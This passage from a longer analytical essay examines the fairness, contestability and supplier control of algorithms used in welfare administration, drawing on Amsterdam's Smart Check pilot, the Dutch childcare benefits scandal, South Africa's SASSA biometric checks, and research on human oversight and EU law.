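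Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw gained access to the model and its results. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city took most of the precautions specialists recommend. It chose a type of model that lets people trace scores back to their causes. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city consulted its data protection officer, outside academics and the consultancy Deloitte. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the government's public entry on Smart Check, one employee would confirm that a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it and a third would decide.

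The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could reproduce any prejudice in them. The city therefore tested the first version on applications it had already received, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results by nationality, which depend heavily on the choice of measure.

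| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged people, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the second measure and non-Dutch applicants on the other three. Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, people with a non-Western nationality fared almost twice as badly as people with a Western one.

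The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. Among those that had not, it did the reverse. The gap almost disappeared. But the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that difference grew after the reweighting.

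In mid-2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that deserved attention. The bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants now fared worse than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of the real population. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. If, for example, the pilot had included 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 100 of the women and 82 of the men, the gap would be 22%. A model that treated both sexes alike would still produce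 a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later told the council that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been hard to justify. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The people involved drew different lessons from the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, now rules out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought the idea was wrong from the start, because nobody should judge citizens by patterns in other people's past behaviour. He also pointed out that a model corrected for nationality could still discriminate against groups such as migrant women.

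The Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, had asked the city to abandon the plan in March 2022. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that a fairer model would not have answered. Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in algorithms, likewise told Cursor in *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that preventing discrimination means addressing its deeper causes, not optimising a model afterwards.

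### The comparison with human decisions

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to its caseworkers. The city's own tests had found that they were also biased, being more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that the city treated going back to caseworkers as if it were not a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody in Amsterdam had tried to correct systematically.

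A city that rejects every imperfect model will sometimes keep a worse way of making decisions. A model's bias is also easier to measure than a person's, since an auditor can run thousands of cases through the model, and it may be easier to correct. Obermeyer and colleagues changed one label and removed most of a disparity that doctors had barely reduced. Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

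But caseworkers and the model have to be compared group by group. Suppose caseworkers wrongly flag 80 people in each of two groups, and a model would wrongly flag 40 in one and 100 in the other. The total falls from 160 to 140, but the second group is worse off. Someone has to justify that to the extra 20 people, and the lower total is not a sufficient justification. Smart Check's first version had this problem because it shifted the excess of wrong flags from women and Dutch nationals to men and migrants.

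A model could outperform the caseworkers and still not be acceptably safe, since both might do more harm than the city should tolerate. The city also has other options, such as simpler rules or fewer investigations. The objection is even weaker in Amsterdam, where the model did not outperform the caseworkers in the live test.

### Who receives the gains

Amsterdam expected Smart Check to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Most of the money would have stayed in the public budget, while wrongly flagged applicants bore the consequences of the errors. Some groups also get faster service more often than others. In the neighbouring city, 93% of people with correct claims in group A pass without a check, compared with 85% in group B. Whether claimants share in the savings depends on how the city uses them. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's council,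 recalls discussing whether the Smart Check budget could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

The same techniques could serve different people. De Zwart asks why the city did not build an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to assistance but have not applied. Such an algorithm's errors would harm residents much less, if a mistaken match led only to an unnecessary letter.

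Claimants can now use AI themselves. An AI *agent* carries out multi-step tasks for a person, such as collecting documents and submitting a form. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that unequal access to agents could create new gaps in power. They distinguish inequality in whether people can get and use agents at all, in how good the agents are, and in how many each person can run at once. A household may have no agent because it cannot afford one or because none works well in its language. A paid agent may plan better and make fewer mistakes than a free one.

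A good agent could answer the city's 14-day letter by finding the payslips and sending them the same afternoon. That would help its user without hurting anyone else, provided the office has enough staff to process the papers. But when people compete for something scarce, one person's agent can put others at a disadvantage. Suppose a city lets 100 flats to the first eligible applicants, and 200 of 1,000 applicants have agents that apply within seconds. Those 200 could take every flat, whereas a lottery would give them about 20. Sharp and colleagues see this kind of direct competition between agents as one reason why unequal access to agents differs from earlier gaps in access to computers.

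They also describe how agents could narrow existing gaps. Paperwork burdens poorer people most, and a publicly provided agent could fill in forms and look for benefits its user has not claimed. Running a model keeps getting cheaper, so a basic agent may soon be good enough for an ordinary application, and agents may differ more in how well they handle complicated disputes and appeals. The argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how far claimants' agents differ today.

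The EU AI Act does not adequately ensure that the benefits of AI agents reach people equitably or that agents make fair decisions, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). A city could act without waiting for new law by keeping services usable without an agent, allocating scarce places by need or by lottery, and offering everyone a free agent. People with the fewest alternatives would depend most on the free agent, so they would also lose the most whenever it failed.

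## Whether people can understand, refuse and challenge decisions

The neighbouring city's model wrongly flags 180 people. If one in five of them appeals and every appeal succeeds, the city corrects 36 mistakes and leaves 144 in place, even though its appeal panel decided every case it heard correctly.

The city will struggle to find out about the other 144. An office that counts every flag as correct until someone overturns it will record 324 of the 360 flags as correct, or 90%, when only half are. If the city trains its next model on those records, the model will learn the mistakes too. In Leveson's approach, anyone controlling a process needs a way to observe it, and objections give an office information that its own database lacks. *Contestability*, the practical ability to get a decision reviewed and corrected, is therefore a safety control as well as a matter of fairness.

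Appeals can also mislead an office, because some people find it easier to appeal than others. The model wrongly flagged 60 people in group A and 120 in group B. Suppose 40% of those in group A appeal but only 10% of those in group B, which makes 24 and 12 appeals. If every appeal succeeds, 36 errors remain in group A and 108 in group B, so the ratio between the groups rises from 2:1 to 3:1. Yet two thirds of the appeals come from group A, so a manager who relied on them would think the model made more errors in that group.

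The office can use the appeals it loses to find other wrong decisions. If staff learn from the 36 cases that the model counts holiday pay as undeclared income, they can look for the same mistake in other files and correct many of the 144 without waiting for a complaint. The model will make the same mistake next month if they correct only the appealed file.

### Where objections get lost

Before an appeal reaches the panel, a person has to learn of the decision, work out what is wrong with it and gather evidence in time. People drop out at each step, and the losses compound. Suppose three quarters of the 180 people read and understand the letter (135), two thirds of those can tell what the office suspects (90), and 40% of those find the papers and the time to appeal (36, the one in five above). If the city rewrote its letters so that all 135 could tell what the office suspected, appeals would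 rise only to 54.

The first city's letter does not mention the model, so a household that sends its papers on time and keeps its payments may never learn that it has been flagged, even if the flag triggers another letter six months later.

A household cannot tell from a request for payslips and bank statements what it might need to correct. If the city wrote that the rent on the claim was €80 higher than the rent in the tenancy agreement, the tenant might be able to settle the matter by telephone. She would not need to know how the model weighs its inputs, but an auditor would need to know this to find out whether the model makes the same mistake about other tenants.

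When evidence is missing, whoever bears the burden of proof loses, and in the city, as under Robodebt, that is the claimant. Appeals also take time. A panel that takes three months to decide cannot help a claimant whose rent is due in three weeks, and a cleaner may drop a good appeal over €60 because she would lose a day's pay to attend the hearing.

A household might want to refuse the model and have an official check its claim instead. The city does not offer this option, so the household can avoid the model only by giving up housing support.

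### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents faced nearly all of these obstacles at once. Under a 2005 law, the tax office pays parents an allowance for registered childcare. It pays in advance, based on the parents' estimate, and calculates the final amount later. Parents must pay part of the cost and prove with bank statements that they did. The state reimburses up to 96% of the cost for the poorest families and 33.3% for those with high incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

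The tax office read the recovery rules as "all or nothing". According to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), which the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law wrote at the Dutch parliament's request, parents who could not prove their hours or their own contribution had to repay the whole year's allowance, even if they had acted in good faith. Demands could go back five years, and in some cases the allowance had been about €30,000 a year.

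Suppose a poor family's childcare costs €8,000 a year, of which an allowance covers €7,680 and the family must pay €320. If the family can prove it paid only €220, a proportionate rule would reclaim €96, the allowance on the missing €100. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family would owe the full €7,680. A rich family with the same bill and the same gap in its records would owe €2,664, because it received less. If officials had labelled parents as fraudsters and the debt exceeded €3,000, the tax office by default added a label of intent or gross negligence, without checking, and refused to let them repay in instalments. Only the poor family's debt would exceed that limit.

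In 2013 the Dutch public learned that a criminal ring had brought people to the Netherlands to register as residents, claim housing and healthcare subsidies, and leave. The case did not involve childcare, but it put the tax office under pressure to be tough on fraud. The office also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its new detection methods. Amnesty International points out that this rewarded the office for reclaiming money whether or not its accusations were right.

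In 2013, the tax office adopted a risk classification model. The model compared each application with past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and gave points for several dozen risk factors. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, and stopped the parents' payments as soon as the model selected their application. The official could label an application fraudulent but received no information about why it had scored highly.

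The factors used to score applicants included "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. The government argued that this did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty answers that scoring people on Dutch citizenship is scoring them on nationality, and it is hard to see how the government could be right.

Officials also singled out groups without using the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. A special fraud team assumed that 80% of the parents it was looking at were "bad" and 20% "good". When the team investigated a childminding agency, the office stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents and in the end found no fraud.

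Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. They could complain only through a telephone call centre, and the Venice Commission reports that internal instructions from 2013 seem to have told staff not to help them. Some parents won in court, but the tax office appealed, and the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 23 October 2019, when it changed its interpretation and began to require proportionality. Parents had a right of appeal, but for years it did not correct the policy because the highest court shared the tax office's reading of the law.

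Warnings from inside the tax office also failed. In 2017 its chief legal adviser wrote a memo about serious problems in the system. Officials left the memo out of the material they prepared for the responsible minister in 2019, and parliament did not receive the full text until December 2020.

In July 2020 the data protection authority concluded that the tax office had discriminated. It later fined the office €2.75 million and called its processing of dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the way the scheme was carried out had breached basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax office. Between 2012 and 2019 the office had accused some 25,000 to 35,000 people of malice or gross negligence.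 In 94% of cases the label was unjustified, because staff had recorded no proper reason, had no clear evidence or had not told the parents the grounds. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published an analysis of all applications from 2014 and 2018, which found that parents of foreign descent had been up to twice as likely to face checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

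### What the algorithm caused

The scandal is partly an example of a dangerous algorithm, as people often describe it. One way to judge how much the algorithm contributed is to imagine removing each cause in turn.

If the tax office had removed citizenship from the model, fewer foreign parents would have been suspected, but those it still selected would have lost their payments at once and owed the same sums. If the office had scrapped the model, officials could still have selected groups by hand, as they did with the Ghanaian applicants. But if the law had limited recovery to the unproven amount, the poor family in the example would have owed €96 instead of €7,680, regardless of how the office had selected them.

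The model helped determine, in a discriminatory way, who came under suspicion. The recovery rule, as the tax office and the courts read it, set the size of the debts. Administrative practice led to unjustified labels and left parents without an answer when they asked for reasons. These causes compounded one another, because a parent whom the model selected unfairly was then subject to a rule that penalised any gap in her paperwork. Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the affair. The Venice Commission did not try to establish causal links between particular facts and failures, so the evidence does not support an exact division of blame.

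The tax office also kept a separate fraud blacklist of 270,000 people. Such a list can do harm even without machine learning. In 2022 the data protection authority fined the office a record €3.7 million over the list, and the authority's chairman said the office had often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters for more than six years, according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

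### Repairing the damage

The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. It expected several thousand victims, but 44,000 people have received compensation. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved, reported that at least 20,000 of these recipients were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). At €30,000 each, their compensation would total at least €600 million.

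The dispute is about whether parents received notice before losing their allowances. The government had decided that stopping an allowance without first sending a "stop letter" was proof of bias, because the parent had no chance to respond. Officials warned from the start that many of these parents had received letters. Political leaders assumed the records were incomplete and would not let staff use them, reportedly for fear of seeming to distrust the victims again. In 2026 government auditors found the records accurate. The ministry did not explicitly deny the newspaper's findings, but said nobody could tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

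Redress is still slow. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), the foundation that handles most claims for further damages was closing about 300 a month in September 2026. It needed to close at least 675 a month for the government to meet its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Four in five parents choose the foundation, where they can tell their story, even though the ministry's online form is about three times as fast. They may want somebody to hear them, or they may not trust a government form, but the figures don't show which.

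Some harms may be beyond repair. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that some parents lost custody of their children, and that a promised review of the removal files will not go ahead for now. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one mother. The state had reclaimed large sums from her over eight years, partly by withholding her other allowances. The judges found that the family's severe financial distress was foreseeable and that the state should have weighed the children's interests. They stressed that the case was exceptional and does not establish liability to every affected child, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*.

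### Officials as a safeguard

The Dutch risk model formally had human oversight because an official reviewed every application it selected, but the official did not know why the model had selected it. Governments often offer human review as an answer to concerns about automation, but the evidence that it works is mixed.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people working with automated systems can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation. She named this risk after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, though here the person protects the system. An investigator in the city who approves a bad flag might face discipline, even though the managers who chose the model also set her caseload. If she handles all 400 flags a month alone, over 20 eight-hour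 working days, she has 24 minutes for each.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting which outputs are wrong. As a result, promising oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts responsibility onto frontline staff. Green recommends that before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

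An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports the first criticism. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before fairness and asked for guidance on when to overrule the AI. The participants were bankers and recruiters doing a simulated task, and public-service caseworkers have different duties, though many have no clearer instructions on when to overrule an AI system.

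*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. People did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes. The third experiment, conducted with civil servants shortly after the benefits scandal broke, did not find this pattern. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

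*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, analysed a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering about 1,900 criminal cases in which a judge had to decide whether to demand cash bail. In roughly half the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a risk score with a recommendation. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but the algorithm alone would have made less accurate decisions than the judge. This is good evidence that a human decision-maker can improve on an algorithm's decisions, but it comes from one county, and the judge had a courtroom, a file and full authority to disagree, which few benefits investigators have.

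Staff who know their work often correct a tool's mistakes without reporting them. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which child welfare caseworkers overrode bad recommendations or adjusted the inputs until the output looked right. This protects the family, but adjusting the inputs also hides the fault from whoever maintains the tool.

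In a study at a large Canadian child welfare agency, researchers used language models to find passages in caseworkers' notes that related to the goals in a family's plan. The agency was worried about keeping families involved for longer than necessary. The models could identify progress and gaps, but they missed the turning points that take social work training to recognise, which practitioners most wanted help finding. The models ran on the agency's own computers to protect families' privacy, and included Llama 3.1, which is now well behind the best available. Stronger models might miss less, but they still could not use knowledge that caseworkers never wrote down.

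On this evidence, Green is right that an office cannot assume its reviewers will catch mistakes, but too pessimistic if he means they never do. The city could test its investigators by mixing claims it knows to be correct into the flagged pile and counting how many they clear. At the contract's minimum accuracy, an investigator who agreed with every flag would be right 60% of the time, so a high rate of agreement with the model does not by itself show that investigators are catching its mistakes.

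### Rights to an explanation and a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are wide, and allow such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents or if a law authorises them. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision. Under the third, which suits governments best, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 leaves their content largely to that law.

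The word "solely" seemed to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a welfare model's score could count as a decision if the office hardly ever departs from it. The city would argue that its score leads only to a letter. A tenant whose rent money stops because she missed the deadline could reply that no official used any judgement between the flag and the suspension.

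In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain, after an Austrian customer failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data in a way she can understand, and a complicated formula is not enough. A trade secret does not automatically entitle the company to refuse, because a court or regulator can examine the secret and weigh both sides' interests.

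Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when a human makes the final decision. A person who receives a significant adverse decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The right depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed until December 2027.

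The Dutch official who reviewed a high score without seeing the reasons for it could not have given such an explanation, so the right would have forced the tax office to change how the model reported its results. It would not have changed the debts, because Article 86 entitles a parent to learn why she owes €7,680, but the benefit rules and the courts determine whether she has to pay. All of these rights also depend on individuals using them, so people drop out at the same steps as they do in an appeal.

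### A face scan for R370

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to people who live on less than R624 a month. In June 2024, about a week before payment dates, the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) told many recipients that they had to verify their identity before it would pay them. To do this, a recipient follows an online link and takes a good-quality photograph of herself, which facial recognition software compares with one in a government database (Daily Maverick, 2024). Scores of people missed their June grant.

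The scan requires a smartphone and mobile data. GroundUp's opinion piece *SASSA’s fraud management system is fraught with danger* calls it irrational to expect people poor enough to qualify for a grant to have these. In July SASSA began to help people without smartphones, but only as a pilot in Nelson Mandela Bay, according to GroundUp's *Beneficiaries are still battling with SASSA’s new biometric system*. *Beyond digital rights* (Khene and Zaber, 2025) reports that Black Sash, a human rights organisation, was receiving 35 calls a week from people who could not open the verification links because they lacked a smartphone or data. The number of people affected is probably much higher, since someone who cannot afford data may not know of Black Sash or have credit to call.

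A recipient who agrees to the face scan has consented only in a weak sense, because she loses the grant if she refuses. For someone living just under the income limit, the R370 is worth more than half of her other income. South African data protection law defines consent as voluntary, and under the GDPR, consent given to a public authority is unlikely to be free when there is a clear imbalance between the parties. SASSA may have other legal grounds for the scan. If so, it would be more honest to call the scan compulsory and justify it as such.

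SASSA justifies the identity check by pointing to fraud. The writers in GroundUp objected that the agency had given no evidence of systematic fraud, and that the grant reached only about half of those eligible, so wrongful exclusion looked like the bigger problem. Later that year, however, two students at Stellenbosch University found that strangers had applied for the grant in the names of many of their fellow students. An identity check can protect people whose names are used this way, because somebody else may otherwise collect their grant.

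SASSA has since expanded biometric checks. From September 2025 it required fingerprints or a face scan for all new grant applications, as TechCentral's *Fingerprints, facial scans now mandatory for Sassa grants* reports. In October, a committee of the Parliament of South Africa (2025) welcomed the progress of registration in KwaZulu-Natal. The agency pays about 28 million people a month, according to GroundUp's *SASSA's new biometric tests*. If it checked all of them and the software wrongly rejected 1%, 280,000 people would have to prove who they are another way.

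Most of the harm comes from what happens to recipients who fail or refuse the identity scan. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) could keep paying approved recipients until an official had checked a failed match, and let anyone verify their identity in person at an office or a post office. Recipients could then refuse the scan and keep the grant, and the agency would still catch impostors. This would require more staff time and some travel, and a few impostors would collect an extra payment or two.

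### The cost of appeals and discretion

More appeals and more discretion have drawbacks. Hearings take time and money that an office could spend on other claimants. If the city's panel can hear 30 appeals a month and 36 arrive, 72 people will be waiting after a year, and a new appellant will wait more than two months. Some people whose claims are wrong will appeal just to keep the money coming. Discretion also lets officials treat the same facts differently and act on prejudice. Dutch officials, for example, were selecting cases by hand when they picked out families with Caribbean roots and spoke of an "Antillean nest".

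Before Dutch lawmakers passed the 2005 law, the Council for the Judiciary, which speaks for the courts, raised a version of this objection. It warned that a hardship clause could cause conflict and lead to frequent appeals, according to the Venice Commission. Parliament adopted a clause too narrow to be of practical use. The Council may well have been right about appeals, and the country avoided some hearings, but twenty years later it is processing tens of thousands of compensation claims.

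The all-or-nothing rule also treated every missing signature the same way, and that consistency was much of what was wrong with it. Consistency is worth having when the rule is sound, and an appeal panel can preserve it by publishing its decisions and following them. An office can also limit discretion more tightly when a decision would harm the claimant. It might let one caseworker forgive a small error or extend a deadline, but require written reasons and a second official before anyone stops a payment. This guards against prejudice where it would do the most damage, though it will allow some favouritism.

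Delay hurts most when the household has no income while it waits. If payments continue until the panel decides, the office pays for its own backlog and has a reason to shorten it. Checking flags before acting on them can also take less staff time per corrected error than waiting for appeals. Suppose an appeal takes three hours of staff time and a telephone check takes one. Hearing 36 appeals takes 108 hours and corrects 36 errors. Checking all 360 flags takes 360 hours and, if the officials get every case right, corrects all 180 errors. The extra 252 hours would correct the 144 errors that nobody appealed against, at an hour and three quarters each.

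## Who controls the systems that governments depend on

The city's appeal panel can restore a household's payment, but it cannot change the model that flagged the claim. Only the company can do that, and the households have no say over the company. Even if the company is competent and has never misused its position, some philosophers would consider this arrangement wrong, and a safety engineer could consider it a hazard.

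### Power that nobody uses

In *Automatic Authorities*, a philosophical account of AI and power, Lazar (2024) distinguishes the *power to* do things from *power over* other people. One party has power over another when it can significantly affect the other's interests, options or beliefs and the other cannot do the same. Such power varies in degree (how strongly it can affect someone), scope (how much of their life it affects) and concentration (how many people it affects).

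The company's power over a tenant is high in degree, because a flag can lead to her losing her rent money, but narrow in scope, because it concerns only housing support. How concentrated the power is depends on the company's other customers. If 50 cities of the same size buy the same model, one change to the scoring affects a million households. Lazar gives the example of the company behind COMPAS, whose chief executive can influence bail decisions across several American jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Previously, nobody could do this without going through legislatures and courts.

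A power imbalance becomes *domination* when nothing effectively checks the stronger side. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies the political philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination to AI. Under this definition, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, at will and with impunity, in some of the choices the other could make, even if he never does.

The usual illustration is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, this slave would be largely free, and he would become freer as he learned to keep his master in a good mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the case of a colony that an empire governs lightly. After independence, the colony's own government may pass more laws than the empire did, yet few people would say that the colonists had become less free. "Republicanism"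 here means the tradition in political thought that equates freedom with the absence of domination, and is unrelated to the American party.

Philosophers in this tradition disagree about what counts as an effective check on power. Some think it is enough to have reliable rules that everyone knows. Others think the people concerned must control the power themselves, directly or through representatives. A strict contract with the software company might satisfy the first group, but the second would also ask whether tenants had a say in its terms.

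Lazar sets three standards for anyone who exercises power through an algorithm:

- **What:** the power must serve a justified purpose.
- **How:** it must follow proper procedures, which include treating like cases alike, giving reasons people can understand, letting them contest decisions, and reviewing or removing those who persistently misuse it.
- **Who:** the people exercising it must have the authority to do so.

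The city's purpose, finding claims that contain errors, is easy to justify. Its procedures are harder to justify, since the letter does not mention the model and a household cannot appeal against a flag. Voters gave the elected council authority to run housing support, but nobody authorised an engineer at the company to decide whether holiday pay should make a claim look suspicious. Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024) argues that the standards of procedure and authority are especially strict for power that governs people. Procedures also give the weaker side some power. For example, if the city must state its reasons before it stops a payment, a tenant can force it to do so.

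The COVID-19 pandemic showed how a decision can be justified in substance but made by the wrong body. Health authorities wanted smartphone apps to help trace people's contacts, but the apps worked properly only with a Bluetooth system that Google and Apple had designed. The two companies chose a decentralised version that protected privacy but could not support tracing by human staff. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but objects that public health authorities should have made that decision. But the companies' choice also kept governments from building a central record of who had met whom, and people sometimes have reason to welcome an unelected company limiting what their government can do.

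### Whether only harm matters

Critics of Pettit reply that what matters is how likely people are to suffer interference, and that "domination" is an obscure name for insecurity. In their view, if a company will almost certainly never misuse its position, its customers have almost nothing to complain about. Pettit answers that it matters how a society makes interference unlikely, whether by hoping for a kinder master or by taking away some of the master's power.

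Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, makes another objection to Pettit's account of freedom. He describes a slave with three benevolent masters, none strong enough to interfere with him alone, though any two could do it together. By Pettit's reasoning the slave is dominated because he still depends on their goodwill, however unlikely it is that two of them will join forces. But everybody in a society could be overpowered by some group of other people, and so could anyone who tried to protect them. If the mere possibility of interference removes freedom, then nobody can be free.

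A defender of Pettit could limit domination to cases where one party can interfere without anyone else having to change their mind. Simpson considers and rejects this reply. Even if Simpson's objection to the theory as a whole is right, it does little to help the software company, because the company can withdraw the model by itself.

Unchecked control over a service that people need is a hazard in Leveson's sense, even if nobody has misused it yet. A small yearly chance of misuse also adds up over time. If there is a 2% chance each year that a supplier changes its terms in a way that harms claimants, the chance of it happening at least once in ten years is about 18%. A supplier's intentions can also change with its leadership. Lazar points to Twitter, whose aims changed quickly after its leadership changed in 2022.

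Power can also do harm when no one uses it. Suppose an official can stop any tenant's payment without giving a reason, but has never done so. A tenant who knows this may decide not to complain about a mistake in her file. She then suffers the effects of the mistake, and the office does not get the information it needs to correct other people's files. An engineer who cared only about harm would count this harm, and could look for it by asking tenants why they had not complained.

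The critics are right that the likelihood of abuse should guide how much a city spends on checks. A live bus map needs fewer safeguards against its supplier than a system that can stop rent payments. Pettit's view adds something only where control is unchecked but nobody fears it or is likely to abuse it. In those cases, Pettit would still consider the arrangement wrong, but the risk is close to zero, and calling it unsafe would stretch the meaning of the word.

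### Control along the supply chain

Different organisations usually control different parts of a system. The city currently buys its scoring model, but its own staff could build one instead. The city could also build a tool on top of a commercial *language model*, a general-purpose program that reads and writes text, to check tenancy agreements against claims.

| | Scoring model bought from the company | Scoring model built and run by the city | City's own tool on a commercial language model |
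|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective? | The city sets the accuracy target; the company decides how to meet it | The city | The city writes the instructions; the developer decides what the model will refuse |
| Who trains the model? | The company, on the city's records | City staff | The developer, mostly on data the city has never seen |
| Who can change or withdraw it? | The company | The city | The developer, or a government with power over it |
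| Who holds the data? | The city and the company | The city | The city, and the developer for as long as its terms allow |
| Who sees the logs? | The company; the city gets a monthly summary | The city | The city sees its own requests; the developer may see all its customers' |
| Who can stop it? | The city can ignore the scores; the company can switch them off | The city | The city, the developer or a government with power over it |

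The third column describes some software that governments call their own, such as the UK's Consult, which runs on an OpenAI model. According to Privacy International, the UK technology department calls its partnerships with AI companies "collaborations" rather than procurement because it means to develop the tools further instead of using them as they are. The word could matter because public purchasing rules usually require competition and some published information, and fewer people can check the terms of a deal that falls outside those rules.

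Privacy International also worries that governments are becoming customers and partners of an industry they have to regulate. It compares their enthusiasm for AI with earlier public support for oil, coal and tobacco. The UK has promised £1 billion for AI-related infrastructure, and the EU wants to mobilise €200 billion of investment. A government that invests this much in an industry may hesitate to restrict it. This suspicion about incentives is reasonable, but Privacy International concedes that these relationships are too new for anyone to know how they will turn out.

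The households do not appear in the table. If the city replaces the company's model with its own, control passes from the company to the city, and tenants gain control only to the extent that they can influence the city.

### How dependence grows

The city may find it easy to leave its supplier in the first year but very hard by the tenth, even if neither side plans it. Before the city bought the model, its investigators chose which claims to check. If 15% of them leave each year and their replacements learn only to work from the model's list of scores, fewer than half of the investigators who once chose claims themselves will remain after five years. The city could still cancel the contract, but it would have lost much of the skill it needs to manage without the model.

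The loss is worse if the contract treats the model's workings as a trade secret, because the city may then be unable to show them to a university, a rival bidder or its own auditors. When the contract comes up for renewal, the city's negotiators know little about the product beyond what the seller has told them.

Switching costs also let a supplier charge more than its rivals. Suppose a rival offers an equally good model for €150,000 a year. Switching would cost the city €180,000, because it would have to transfer records, retrain staff and run both systems side by side for a while. Over a three-year contract, the rival would therefore cost €630,000. The present supplier can charge up to €210,000 a year, 40% more than the rival, before the city would save money by switching. If new links to other city databases later double the switching cost, this limit rises to €270,000 a year.

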